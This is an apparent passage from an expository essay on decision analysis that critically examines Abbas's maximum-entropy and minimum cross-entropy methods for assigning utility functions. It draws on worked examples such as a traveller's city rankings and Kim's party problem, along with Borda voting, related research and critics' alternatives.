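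Averaging over the possible utility functions doesn't solve this. With three cities, the adviser thinks there is a 40% chance that Bangkok's utility is above 0.6, and adding Lisbon raises that chance to 64%.

The change is reasonable in one situation. Suppose the adviser picks Lisbon with no idea where the traveller will rank it, and thinks its utility is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If she then ranks it below Bangkok, this is evidence that Bangkok is fairly high on her scale, because Lisbon is more likely to rank below Bangkok if Bangkok's utility is high. If the adviser started with a uniform distribution for Bangkok's utility, Bayes' rule gives a new mean of 2/3. But advisers rarely choose outcomes this way. They list what the options can lead to, or what a brochure happens to mention, and they may divide one outcome more finely than another. The ranking then provides much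 less evidence about the size of the gaps, or none.

The problem also affects a condition that Abbas argues is essential, that the utility of an outcome shouldn't depend on the probability of getting it. His method meets this condition as long as the list of outcomes stays the same. But he describes the list as containing the outcomes of the decision at hand, and those depend on which lotteries are on offer.

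Suppose the friend changes the offer by moving a one-in-a-thousand chance from Amsterdam to Lisbon. Lisbon now belongs on the list, so Bangkok's utility rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The new offer is slightly better than the old one and is worth just over 0.6. Yet the adviser, who recommended the old offer, now recommends turning this one down.

### The same numbers in voting

Equal steps have a much older use in elections. The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda presented his voting method to the Academy of Sciences in 1770. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one more point for each place higher on a ballot. If the points are rescaled so that last place is worth 0 and first place is worth 1, they equal the utilities that Abbas assigns.

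Borda's reasoning in *On elections by ballot* (1784) is nearly the same too. He considered an elector who ranks A first, B second and C third. B's merit could lie anywhere between A's and C's, and "one has no reason to say" that the elector meant to place B nearer to one than to the other. Borda concluded that the two gaps should count the same.

His method depends on the list of candidates in the same way. In Borda's own example, 21 electors rank three candidates, with 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third. C wins with 47 points, ahead of B with 42 and A with 37. Adding a fourth candidate, D, whom every elector ranks immediately below B, changes the winner. With a first place now worth 4 points, B wins with 63 points and C comes second with 60.

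Elections have a reason for fixed scores that doesn't apply to an adviser with one client. Borda had to combine different people's ballots, and he argued that because the electors are equals, a given place should be worth the same on every ballot. According to the Mathematical Association of America, Borda's method needs this common scoring, but people no longer consider equal gaps between the places essential to it. Voters can accept a scoring rule as a fair procedure without believing it measures how much they like each candidate. Abbas's adviser needs the numbers to represent one person's preferences, so fairness between people can't justify them.

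### A similar pattern in people's judgments

Psychologists have found that people's probability estimates also depend on how the possibilities are listed, an effect they call partition dependence. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports that people's estimates are biased towards giving equal probability to each event the analyst has specified. The paper suggests that people typically start from equal probabilities, much as Laplace's principle recommends.

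The effect seems real but variable. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich, supports it overall but finds that it depends more on context than expected. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) treats it as a distortion and proposes a model that would let analysts separate people's reported beliefs from their underlying ones. The equal-steps rule builds into utilities a dependence that analysts are trying to remove from probability estimates.

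Researchers do not seem to have tested how much this matters for utilities that an adviser assigns by Abbas's method. The MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, lists twenty works that cite Abbas, and none has partition dependence in its title. In *Patients' perceptions and treatment effectiveness* (2012), Murphy, Friesner and Rosenman cite both Abbas and a review of partition dependence, but they study whether patients' past treatment affects how well they expect further treatment to work.

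### Fixing the list or the starting point

One way to keep the utilities from changing when an option is added or removed is to settle the list in advance and use it for every decision. This can work where a standard list exists, as with the 17 health states in Neslo and Cooke's study.

But whoever writes the list partly decides the utilities. On a list of 17 states, the tenth from the bottom always gets 9/16, however good or bad it is. If the list distinguishes many mild conditions and only a few severe ones, differences between mild conditions take up most of the scale. A long list also requires more ranking from a client who may have been too ill or too busy to answer questions in the first place.

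The adviser can instead choose a starting point that doesn't depend on the list. Suppose the adviser first assigns half the scale to the gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok and half to the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff. When Lisbon appears, the adviser divides only the lower half. The steps become, for example, (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), so Bangkok stays at 1/2. For sums of money, a reference density serves the same purpose by assigning a share of the scale to every range of amounts. Listing another amount within a range doesn't change that range's share.

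Abbas allows for such starting points in an extension of the method called minimum cross-entropy utility, which chooses the utility function closest to the reference density among those that fit the known preferences. When the adviser knows only the ranking, however, any increasing reference function already fits, so the method returns it unchanged. The utilities then come entirely from the adviser's starting point.

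Equal steps have the same weakness, though it is less visible. *Generalized Ordinal Priority Approach for Multi-Attribute Decision-Making under Incomplete Preference Information* (2024), which applies these methods to ranked outcomes, shows that maximizing entropy is a special case of minimizing cross-entropy, with a uniform starting point. An adviser who maximizes the entropy of a list therefore starts from an equal share for every gap on it. Openly choosing a different starting point removes the dependence on the list, but the adviser then has to defend that choice.

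### Infinitely many outcomes

The steps can't all be equal when the list never ends, because they must sum to one. Infinitely many equal steps would sum to infinity if each were positive and to zero if each were zero.

In *Asymptotic Maximum Entropy Principle for Utility Elicitation under High Uncertainty*, Hadfi and Ito (2012) tried to extend Abbas's method to decisions with too many outcomes for anyone to assess. Their example is the design of a Boeing 747-400, which has about six million parts. Even with only two choices for each part, there are 2^6,000,000 possible designs, which they treat as infinite.

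They point out that entropy is no longer continuous on an infinite list, so it fails one of the requirements that Abbas uses to justify it. Their proof uses lists that come ever closer to a single jump, which has an entropy of zero. In one, the first step is 0.9 and the remaining 0.1 is spread evenly over 2^100 further steps, which gives an entropy of about 10.5 bits. In a later list, the first step is 0.99 and the remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over 2^10,000 steps. This list is closer to a single jump, but its entropy is about 100 bits. Entropy can therefore grow without limit while almost the whole scale stays in one step, and no list has the highest entropy.

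Hadfi and Ito solve this by returning to a finite number of outcomes, M. The person assesses a manageable number of steps, L, which together take up a share γ of the scale. The remaining steps are equal, so each is (1 − γ)/(M − L).

This gives a definite answer only because someone has chosen M and γ. If γ were also set by maximizing entropy, the assessed steps would have little effect. With three equal assessed steps and 997 others, entropy is highest when all 1,000 steps are the same size, which leaves only 0.3% of the scale for the three assessed steps. The aircraft example doesn't need an infinite list, since 2^6,000,000 is finite and allows equal steps. The problem is that Abbas's method starts from a complete ranking, and nobody could rank that many designs.

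## Turning known preferences into constraints and solving for the utility function

Once the adviser knows more than a ranking, such as a few utility values or two lotteries the person likes equally, the utility steps must fit that information too. Abbas's method can treat most such information the same way, because a lottery's expected utility is a weighted sum of the steps.

### Expected utility, dollar by dollar

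Suppose a lottery pays $0 with probability 1/4, $40 with probability 1/4 and $100 with probability 1/2, and the utility of $40 is 0.57. The usual way to calculate expected utility is to multiply each prize's utility by its probability and add the results, which gives 0.25 × 0.57 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6425. One can also count upwards from $0. The first $40 adds 0.57 in utility, and the lottery pays it with probability 3/4. The next $60 adds 0.43, and the lottery pays it with probability 1/2. The total is the same, 0.75 × 0.57 + 0.5 × 0.43 = 0.6425.

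For any lottery on a range from a to b, let F(x) be the probability that it pays x or less. Abbas and Matheson, in *Utility-Probability Duality*, use integration by parts to get

∫ U(x) dF(x) = U(b)F(b) − U(a)F(a) − ∫ F(x)u(x) dx = 1 − ∫ F(x)u(x) dx.

The first term is 1 because U and F both reach 1 at the top of the range, and the second is 0 because the worst outcome has a utility of 0. Since the utility density u(x) integrates to 1, the result also equals ∫ (1 − F(x))u(x) dx. This is the dollar-by-dollar sum, in which the utility of each extra dollar is weighted by the chance of getting it.

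The expected utility is therefore linear in the density. Any statement that the person likes two things equally becomes a linear equation:

- If $40 has a utility of 0.57, the density from $0 to $40 must integrate to 0.57.
- If a coin toss between $0 and $100 is worth $21 to her, the density from $0 to $21 must integrate to 1/2.
- If she is indifferent between two lotteries with cumulative probabilities F and G, then ∫ (G(x) − F(x))u(x) dx = 0.

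All three have the form ∫ h(x)u(x) dx = μ, where the adviser knows the function h and the number μ. A strict preference for one lottery over another gives an inequality of the same form.

Because the constraints are linear, a mixture of two utility functions that fit them also fits. A mixture of two different densities has higher entropy than the average of their entropies, so at most one density that fits the constraints can have the highest entropy.

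Some information doesn't have this form. An adviser might know that a person's utility function is exponential without knowing how strongly she dislikes risk. A mixture of two exponential functions generally isn't exponential, so no set of linear constraints can express this knowledge.

### The general solution

The adviser now has to find the density with the highest entropy that integrates to one and satisfies n constraints, ∫ hᵢ(x)u(x) dx = μᵢ. Abbas uses a Lagrange multiplier for each condition, as in the case of equal steps, and maximizes

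−∫ u ln u dx − λ₀(∫ u dx − 1) − λ₁(∫ h₁u dx − μ₁) − … − λₙ(∫ hₙu dx − μₙ).

Setting the derivative with respect to u(x) to zero at each x gives

−ln u(x) − 1 − λ₀ − λ₁h₁(x) − … − λₙhₙ(x) = 0,

and therefore

u(x) = exp(−1 − λ₀ − λ₁h₁(x) − … − λₙhₙ(x)).

The density is the exponential of a weighted sum of the constraint functions. An exponential is always positive, so the adviser doesn't have to add a separate constraint to keep the density from being negative. The weights, called multipliers, are the numbers that make the constraints hold, and finding them usually takes a computer. If the constraints force the density to zero somewhere, the formula applies only to the rest of the range. For example, if the person is indifferent between $40 and $50, the density is zero between those amounts.

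The solution also gives a formula for risk aversion. Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt measured a person's risk aversion at x by −U″(x)/U′(x). For a small fair gamble, the amount she would give up to avoid it is about half this number times the variance of the gamble. Since U′ is the utility density, the measure equals the downward slope of ln u(x), which is

λ₁h₁′(x) + λ₂h₂′(x) + … + λₙhₙ′(x).

Each constraint adds its own term to the person's risk aversion, in proportion to the slope of its constraint function.

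### Which constraints give which utility functions

Abbas shows that simple choices of h lead to many of the utility functions economists already use. An average of x or x², weighted by the utility density, is called a "moment" of the utility function, as it is for a probability density.

| What the adviser knows, besides the range | Utility density | Utility function | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
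| Nothing | Constant | Straight line (risk neutral) | 0 |
| The average of x | Proportional to exp(−λ₁x) | Exponential | λ₁, the same at every x |
| The averages of x and x² | Proportional to exp(−λ₁x − λ₂x²) | S-shaped, on the whole number line | λ₁ + 2λ₂x |
| The average of ln(x + c), for a chosen c | Proportional to (x + c)^(−λ₁) | HARA family, which includes logarithmic and power functions | λ₁/(x + c) |
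| The averages of ln x and ln(1 − x), on a range from 0 to 1 | Beta density | Cumulative beta function | λ₁/x − λ₂/(1 − x) |
| The utilities of certain amounts | Constant between those amounts | Straight pieces that meet at those amounts | 0 within each piece |

HARA stands for hyperbolic absolute risk aversion. In the form shown here, with λ₁ and c positive, a person's risk aversion falls as she gets richer.

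Abbas identifies the S-shape with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people treat gains and losses. However, the S-shape appears when x can be any number, but on a limited range the same two constraints can also give a curve that bends only one way, or an S in reverse. Even on the whole number line, the match with prospect theory is inexact, because the density is a bell curve, symmetric about its peak. If the peak is at the person's present wealth, a loss of $50 matters to her as much as a gain of $50, whereas in prospect theory losses matter more.

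### What a moment means as a preference

A person can say that $40 is worth a 57% chance of $100 to her, but hardly anyone knows the first moment of their own utility function. The linearity identity turns finding the first moment into a question she could answer. Let x run from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for $100. A uniform lottery, which is equally likely to pay any amount in this range, has cumulative probability F(x) = x, so its expected utility is 1 − ∫ x u(x) dx. The first moment is therefore one minus the expected utility of a uniform lottery.

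Suppose she likes the uniform lottery as much as a 72% chance of $100. The first moment is then 0.28, and the maximum-entropy utility function is exponential with γ at about 3. She is the risk-averse person from earlier, who values a coin toss between $0 and $100 at about $21. On a range with no upper limit, the first moment is 1/γ, which decision analysts call the person's risk tolerance, but no uniform lottery exists on such a range.

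Similarly, the second moment is one minus the expected utility of a lottery that pays the higher of two independent draws from the uniform lottery, since the chance that both draws are x or less is x². Any increasing constraint function on a limited range, once rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the cumulative probability of some lottery. For the average of ln(x + 40) on a range from $0 to $100, that lottery pays amounts near $0 three and a half times as often as amounts near $100. An adviser could describe such a lottery to a client, though few would think to.

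The shape of the utility function depends heavily on which question the adviser asks, even if the same person answers each one truthfully. Her answer about the uniform lottery gave an exponential curve and a utility of about 0.82 for $50. If the adviser asks her about the coin toss instead, she says $21. The method then returns two straight lines, one from 0 at $0 to 0.5 at $21 and the other from there to 1 at $100, which give $50 a utility of about 0.68.

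### Whether covering the common forms supports the method

Abbas presents the range of familiar functions in the table as the first application of the method, and Dionisio and Reis repeat most of the list. It is not impressive that a single principle leads to functions economists had reached by other routes, because the principle can lead to almost any function. Athreya (2009), in *Entropy maximization*, proved that every probability density is the unique maximizer of relative entropy in some suitable class, and the same mathematics applies to utility densities.

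An adviser can always get a favourite utility density by claiming to constrain its logarithm. Take a strange density with peaks at $37 and $81, and let h(x) be its logarithm. If the adviser requires the average of h to equal its average under that density, the general solution returns the same density. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician and critic of the maximum-entropy principle, makes this point in his online notebook *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006).

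Engineers had already studied the inverse problem of finding the constraints under which a known density has the highest entropy, in *On the inverse problem of entropy maximizations*. Abbas explains this problem in his appendix and uses it to find the constraints for the beta density. So an adviser can use the list of familiar forms to see what each function implicitly takes as known, but the list isn't evidence that people's utilities have high entropy.

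Clients supply utility values, sure amounts that they would accept for a gamble, and comparisons between gambles with a few prizes. The cumulative probabilities of such gambles change only in jumps, so every h is constant between jumps, and so is the density. The maximum-entropy utility function is therefore piecewise linear, however many of these questions the client answers. The smooth functions in the table come from constraints that have simple formulas, but advisers rarely ask the questions that would produce those constraints.

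### The party problem

In the party example, Kim has put a dollar value on each outcome, from $0 for an outdoor party in the rain to $100 for an outdoor party in the sun. Suppose the adviser knows her utilities at those two amounts and wants to know her utility at the amounts in between.

| Range | Utility at each end | Density per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $20 | 0 to 0.32 | 0.0160 |
| $20 to $40 | 0.32 to 0.57 | 0.0125 |
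| $40 to $50 | 0.57 to 0.67 | 0.0100 |
| $50 to $90 | 0.67 to 0.95 | 0.0070 |
| $90 to $100 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.0050 |

A constant density within each range maximizes entropy, so the utility function joins Kim's answers with straight lines. The utility of $70 is 0.67 + 20 × 0.007 = 0.81.

Abbas generated the example from an exponential function that the adviser doesn't know about. A function in which the value of an extra dollar halves every $50 reproduces all four of Kim's answers and gives $70 a utility of about 0.83. The straight-line estimate at $70 is therefore about 0.02 too low, which is the largest error between $0 and $100.

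That error is small, but it can change the advice. Suppose Kim holds a coin toss that pays either $50 or $90. The straight line between those amounts makes her risk neutral there, so the toss is worth $70. Under her own exponential function, it is worth about $67. If someone offers her $68 for the toss, the adviser will tell her to keep it, although she would rather have the money.

The corners where the straight lines meet cause a different problem. Just below $50, an extra dollar adds 0.010 to Kim's utility, and just above $50 it adds only 0.007. The assigned function therefore implies that if she has exactly $50, she should bet a dollar only if her chance of winning is at least 59%, while if she has $60, a 50% chance is enough. Nothing about Kim changes so sharply at $50. The corner is there because the adviser asked about that amount. Under her exponential function, she needs a chance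 of just over 50% in both cases.

In *Estimating utility functions using generalized maximum entropy*, Pires, Dionísio and Coelho (2013) object that Abbas defines the utility density as the slope of the utility function, but a function with corners has no slope at those points. They add that corners can cause trouble when an adviser uses the function to solve other problems, such as choosing a portfolio. The conflict with the definition is minor, since a density can jump at a few points without affecting any area under it. The practical objection is stronger, because the corners change the advice about small bets.

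### Minimum cross-entropy utility

Abbas's remedy is minimum cross-entropy utility, which starts from a reference density q(x), the adviser's first guess at the person's utility density. Among the densities that meet the constraints, the adviser picks the one that minimizes

∫ u(x) ln(u(x)/q(x)) dx.

This is the relative entropy of u with respect to q, which is zero when the two densities are the same and positive otherwise. The derivation is almost the same as before and leads to

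u(x) = q(x) exp(−1 − λ₀ − λ₁h₁(x) − … − λₙhₙ(x)).

The person's risk aversion is therefore the reference function's risk aversion plus the terms from the constraints. Whether any reference density can count as neutral is a separate problem.

For Kim, Abbas uses a reference density proportional to 1/(x + 40), which corresponds to a logarithmic utility function. Within each range in the table above, the new density has the shape of the reference density, rescaled so that the utilities at both ends still match Kim's answers. The reference function completes 54.6% of its increase from $50 to $90 by $70. Kim's utility at $70 is therefore 0.67 + 0.546 × 0.28, or about 0.82, which is closer to the 0.83 given by her exponential function. The corner at $50 also becomes less sharp, because the density now drops by about 10% there instead of 30%.

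The example makes the method look somewhat too good, because this reference function was already within about 0.02 of Kim's own utility function at every amount she was asked about. An adviser who wrongly thought that Kim liked risk might have used the mirror image, with a density proportional to 1/(140 − x). The table compares the utility of $70 under the three reference densities, before and after using Kim's four answers.

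| Reference density | Utility of $70 from the reference alone | Utility of $70 with Kim's four answers |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Logarithmic | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Mirror image of the logarithmic one | 0.55 | 0.79 |

Kim's answers correct most of the error from the bad guess. *Generalized Ordinal Priority Approach for Multi-Attribute Decision-Making under Incomplete Preference Information* reports the same pattern in an example with seven ranked alternatives. The known preferences largely set the overall curve, while the reference density affected its shape between the known points. The paper presents this as an advantage because a person's attitude to risk is hard to measure.

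That protection depends on how closely the answers are spaced. Kim's answers only limit the utility of $70 to between 0.67 and 0.95, and a reference density with a tall enough peak at $60 would push it close to 0.95.

### Compared with ordinary curve fitting

Abbas argues that the maximum-entropy approach gives a unique function and assumes no structure beyond what the person's preferences support. He objects that if an adviser instead draws a curve through Kim's answers, or chooses a formula and adjusts it until it fits, the result depends on the formula or on the degree of the polynomials that the adviser joins together.

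Joining points with straight lines is a standard method of curve fitting that uses first-degree polynomials. For Kim's data, it gives the same function as the maximum-entropy method. Abbas's principle offers a reason for choosing straight lines, but that reason is only as good as the case for making the utility steps even.

Assuming a formula for the utility function is risky, but the right formula can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. If the adviser knows that Kim's function is exponential, her single answer of 0.67 at $50 is enough to calculate that the utility of $70 is 0.83. The maximum-entropy function still gives 0.81 after four answers.

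The adviser can also check an exponential formula against Kim's answers, because the first answer fixes the curve and the other three show how well it fits. The maximum-entropy function passes through any values Kim gives, as long as they rise with the amount of money, so a good fit is no evidence for it. To test it, the adviser has to hold back some of her answers and see how well the function predicts them.

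### When answers are wrong or conflict

Pires and colleagues also object that Abbas's method assumes utility values are measured without error. Suppose Kim misjudges slightly and says 0.70 for $50 instead of 0.67. The density between $40 and $50 rises to 0.013 per dollar, above the 0.0125 between $20 and $40. Because the method can't treat the extra 0.03 as a slip, the assigned function makes Kim risk seeking around $40, although she dislikes risk at every amount.

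With more questions, such slips can leave no solution. Suppose Kim gives her original four answers and then says that a coin toss between $20 and $90 is worth $50 to her. The expected utility of the toss is (0.32 + 0.95)/2 = 0.635, but she has said the utility of $50 is 0.67, so no density satisfies both equations. Under her exponential function, the toss is worth about $47, so an error of $3 is enough to rule out a solution.

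The adviser can ask Kim which answer she would like to change. If she isn't available, the adviser has to relax the constraints. *Generalized Ordinal Priority Approach* suggests three ways to do this in its own model, which combines the judgments of several experts. An analyst can let the constraints fail by small amounts up to a fixed total, shift an alternative's position in the ranking by a set fraction of a place, or assume that a limited share of an expert's comparisons are wrong. In each case someone has to decide how much error to allow.

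The paper treats inconsistencies as small measurement errors that hide the person's true intentions. This seems right for Kim's $3, but not for someone who switches between the tickets in Allais's example and stands by both choices. No utility function fits both choices, so relaxing the constraints produces a function that contradicts at least one of them.

### Generalized maximum entropy

Pires and colleagues avoid both of their objections by using generalized maximum entropy, which Amos Golan and George Judge developed for regression. This method allows for errors in the answers and produces a smooth curve, but the analyst has to choose a formula for the utility function, which Abbas wanted to avoid.

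They used the power function y = x^r, where x is an amount of money and y its utility, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking logarithms gives a straight-line equation with an error term,

ln y = r ln x + e.

Ordinary least squares chooses the r that minimizes the sum of squared errors. Generalized maximum entropy starts with a list of possible values for r, called its support, such as nine evenly spaced values from −1 to 3. It assigns a probability to each value and uses the probability-weighted average as the estimate. It does the same for the error in each answer, here with the values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. It chooses the probabilities with the highest total entropy among those that make the equation hold exactly for every answer.

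Equal probabilities would make r equal to 1 and every error equal to 0. The data generally rule this out, so the method moves r away from 1, but only as far as the data justify. The errors account for the remaining mismatch, so answers that conflict slightly no longer prevent a solution. Because the method maximizes the entropy of probabilities over possible values of r and of the errors, it is much closer to Jaynes's principle than to Abbas's analogy between utility steps and probabilities.

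The data came from an earlier experiment by Abdellaoui and colleagues, with only six observations for each of 47 students at the École Normale Supérieure de Cachan. Pires and colleagues estimated r separately for each student. They tried 27 supports, combining three centres (0.5, 1 and 1.5), three widths (4, 8 and 16) and three numbers of points (9, 17 and 33). To measure precision, they resampled the data 2,000 times and computed confidence intervals for both methods.

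The least-squares estimates of r ranged from 0.59 to 2.64, and the maximum-entropy estimates were close to them. The difference shrank as the support widened, because a wide support lets r move away from the centre with less loss of entropy. Changing the centre had little effect except when the support was narrow, and changing the number of points had almost no effect. The confidence intervals from generalized maximum entropy were almost always narrower, but this advantage also shrank as the support widened. The average standard errors of the two methods did not differ significantly in any of the 27 versions.

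Pires and colleagues mislabel the values of r in y = x^r, describing r above 1 as risk averse and r below 1 as risk seeking. A risk-averse curve flattens as x grows, which happens here only if r is below 1. The mistake doesn't affect the comparison between the two methods, but it would reverse any conclusion about the students' attitudes to risk.

Ferreira and Dionísio (2013) also compared generalized maximum entropy with least squares in *An application of general maximum entropy to utility*, using linear, logarithmic and power functions, and reported that generalized maximum entropy was more accurate.

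Narrower intervals are only limited evidence that a method is more accurate. A method that ignored the students' answers and always returned r = 1 would have the narrowest intervals possible. Pires and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that generalized maximum entropy is biased and that a narrower support increases both precision and bias. Nobody knows the students' true values of r, so these data can't show which method came closer to them. Simulations allow that comparison because the researcher sets the true value. Pires and colleagues cite simulations by Mittelhammer, Cardell and Marsh in which generalized maximum entropy with wide supports often did better than least squares, especially in samples of fewer than 25. Least squares had no obvious defect in the students' data, where its usual assumptions passed the standard tests for all 47 students, although tests on six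 observations can detect only large violations.

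## Preferences that give only a direction

Kim's answers in the party problem gave equations, such as a utility of exactly 0.57 for $40. More often, an adviser knows which option a person chose but not how strongly they preferred it, which gives only an inequality. Abbas's method accepts inequalities, but each one either leaves the assigned utilities unchanged or leads to utilities that imply the person is indifferent between the two options.

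### Learning from observed choices

Suppose an observer sees someone choose a lottery with cumulative probabilities F over one with cumulative probabilities G. If she maximizes expected utility, her utility density u must satisfy

∫ (G(x) − F(x))u(x) dx ≥ 0.

Abbas adds one such condition for each choice and again finds the density with the highest entropy. With a single choice, the solution is proportional to exp(λ(G(x) − F(x))), where the multiplier λ is zero or positive. The difference G(x) − F(x) is how much more likely the chosen lottery was than the rejected one to pay more than x. The method therefore assigns more utility to the dollars that the chosen lottery was more likely to deliver.

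Abbas illustrates this with a simulated person whose utility function is exponential, with a risk tolerance of $300,000, on a range from $0 to $1 million. The observer at first knows only the range and so assigns a straight line, which gives $500,000 a utility of 0.5, while her utility for it is about 0.84. The observer then watches her choose between two lotteries three times. Each choice adds an inequality, and the assigned curve bends towards hers.

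How fast this happens depends on which choices she faces. She values a coin toss between $0 and $1 million at about $197,000, so she would take any of the sure amounts in the table below instead of the toss. In each row, the observer sees only that one choice.

| What the observer sees | Utility assigned to $500,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| She takes $600,000 over the toss | 0.50 |
| She takes $400,000 over the toss | 0.58 |
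| She takes $200,000 over the toss | 0.69 |

The last choice helps most because she was close to indifferent when she made it. An observer who can't pick the questions may wait a long time to see such a choice.

Abbas assumes that the decision maker maximized expected utility and that the observer knows the lotteries she faced. The second assumption is doubtful in competitive bidding, the application Abbas (2006) proposes. A firm that asks a low price for a contract may dislike the risk of losing it, or may expect strong competition. Its rivals see the bid but not the probabilities the firm assumed, so they don't know which inequality the bid implies.

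### Ties, and choices that change nothing

Suppose someone chooses $40 for sure over a coin toss between $0 and $100. Her utility for $40 must be at least 0.5, but the straight line gives it only 0.4. The highest possible entropy is 4.605 if $40 has a utility of 0.4, 4.585 if it has 0.5 and 4.524 if it has 0.6, and it keeps falling above that. The method therefore gives $40 a utility of exactly 0.5, which treats her as indifferent between the $40 and the toss. If she faces the same choice again, the adviser will call it a tie, and if the sure amount drops to $39, the adviser will recommend the toss.

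Now suppose she takes $60 over the same toss. The straight line already gives $60 a utility of 0.6, which is consistent with her choice, so the adviser gives her the same utility function as someone who has made no choices.

These two cases cover all the possibilities. Ishwar and Moulin, in *On the existence and characterization of the maxent distribution*, show for probability densities that an inequality that holds strictly has a multiplier of zero. The same mathematics applies to utility densities, so an observed choice affects the assigned function only if that function makes the two options equally good.

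An adviser who wants to record a strict preference could require a margin, for example a utility of at least 0.55 for $40. The method then returns exactly 0.55, so the adviser's choice of margin determines the answer. Requiring only "more than 0.5" leaves the problem without a solution, because for any value above 0.5 there is a better one closer to 0.5.

The traveller's case shows how this can affect the advice she gets. With three cities on the list, her ranking alone gives Bangkok a utility of 0.5. She earlier chose to keep a Bangkok ticket rather than take an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, which rules out any value below 0.5. The method still returns 0.5, so the adviser tells her to swap her ticket for a 60% chance of Cardiff. If the adviser had started by treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then ruled out those below 0.5, the average would be 0.75, and the advice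 would be to keep the ticket.

### When the steps have a known order

*Some Notes on Maximum Entropy Utility* criticizes the method for this behaviour. In its main example, the adviser knows that each utility step is at least as large as the one before. The traveller could reveal this about her four cities in two choices. If she prefers an even chance of Amsterdam or Bangkok to Lisbon for sure, Lisbon's utility is at most halfway between theirs, so the second step is at least as large as the first. If she also prefers an even chance of Lisbon or Cardiff to Bangkok for sure, the third step is at least as large as the second.

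Equal steps still satisfy both conditions, so maximum entropy gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), as if she had made neither choice. Lisbon gets a utility of 1/3 and Bangkok 2/3. These are the highest values that her choices allow, because the smallest of the three steps can't exceed 1/3 and the smaller two can't sum to more than 2/3. The paper then adds the condition that the third step exceeds the second by at least as much as the second exceeds the first, and the answer is still three equal steps.

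The paper's other example concerns a vague answer. A lottery gives an equal chance of each of the five better outcomes out of six. The person considers it as good as some chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, but can say only that this chance is between 0.6 and 0.7. Equal steps in utility imply a chance of exactly 0.6, which her answer allows, so the method returns equal steps. It would do the same for "between 0.6 and 0.61" or "between 0.6 and 0.9". The paper argues that the utilities should instead correspond to a chance somewhere inside the interval. If she had said exactly 0.65, the maximum-entropy steps would have fallen from about 0.25 for the first to 0.15 for the last.

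As an alternative, the paper proposes "centralized" utility steps, which are as close as possible to all the corners of the compatible set, the set of utility functions that agree with what the adviser knows. They minimize the sum of squared distances

Σᵢ Σⱼ (Δuᵢ − vᵢⱼ)²,

where vᵢⱼ is the size of step i at corner j. Setting the slope to zero makes each step the average of its values at the corners. For three increasing steps, the compatible set is a triangle with these corners:

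| | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corner | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Another corner | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Equal steps | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average of the three | 2/18 | 5/18 | 11/18 |

Bangkok's utility is now 7/18 (about 0.39) instead of 0.67. If the traveller is offered an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam in exchange for a Bangkok ticket, they should accept under the centralized steps and refuse under the equal ones.

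For K increasing steps, the smallest is 1/K², the next is (1/K)(1/K + 1/(K − 1)), and so on up to the largest, (1/K)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K). Decision analysts already knew these numbers as rank-order-centroid weights, which they use when someone has ranked several criteria by importance without weighting them. *Ranking voting systems and surrogate weights* (Llamazares, 2024) derives similar centres for the points that voting rules give to each place on a ballot.

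### The two derivations of equal steps now disagree

When the adviser knows only a ranking, averaging over the simplex and choosing the most even list both give equal steps. The two methods give different answers once the adviser also knows the order of the steps, and averaging then gives the centralized steps.

Three steps can be ordered by size in six ways, which divide the simplex into six triangles of equal size. Learning that the steps increase rules out five of the triangles and leaves a uniform distribution on the sixth. The average over a triangle is the average of its corners, so the steps are again (2/18, 5/18, 11/18). The adviser had assigned equal steps only because the largest was unknown, and the traveller's choices now reveal it.

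So Abbas's first argument, taken one step further, supports his critics. According to *Anytime Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (2013), the highest-entropy point and the centre are sure to coincide when the set is the whole simplex or a single point. For sets between these extremes, the distance between the two points depends on the evidence. *Statistical Mechanics of Inference* (2013) compares the two points for probabilities and finds them very close when there are many components and the constraints are weak. Under strong constraints, the distance between them can be about as large as the width of the set.

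Averaging also favours evenness. *Limit Theorems Under Several Linear Constraints* (Gamboa and Venker, 2025) proves, under certain conditions, that when the constraints are equations, the average over the set approaches the point whose components have the largest sum of logarithms as the number of components grows. That sum is another measure of evenness, and it penalizes very small steps much more heavily than entropy does.

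### Whether a direction is evidence about size

Abbas can reply that his rule assumes only what the evidence requires. The traveller's choices imply that the steps don't shrink, and equal steps meet that condition. The centralized answer makes the third step five and a half times the first, which would credit her with a strong preference she never expressed.

Abbas makes the reply formal by adopting axioms that John Shore and Rodney Johnson proposed for probabilities, and argues that maximizing anything other than entropy, or a measure with the same maximum, leads to inconsistencies. Researchers have since proposed similar conditions. One of them, obstinacy, requires the current answer to stay the same unless new information rules it out. *Measure Selection* (Jaeger, 2013) lists obstinacy among several principles that maximum entropy satisfies and the centre of mass does not. The critics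 object to exactly this property when the traveller makes two choices and her assigned utilities don't change.

Jaeger nevertheless doubts that these principles are sufficient. They are plausible if the adviser knows only which possibilities remain, but the adviser also knows that this particular information arrived. Suppose someone says that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Maximum entropy gives 0.6, the value nearest to a fair coin. But the speaker probably tossed the coin many times and put a margin on either side of the observed frequency, which makes 0.75 a better guess. Jaeger proposes favouring the values most likely to have produced the information.

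The same reasoning applies to preferences. If Bangkok's utility were exactly 0.5, the traveller would have been indifferent between keeping her ticket and taking the even chance. If the utility were any higher, she would certainly have kept the ticket. Her choice is therefore weaker evidence for 0.5 than for any other remaining value, yet the method selects 0.5. Likewise, people who volunteer that one gap is larger than another have presumably noticed a difference between the two, and they are more likely to notice a large difference.

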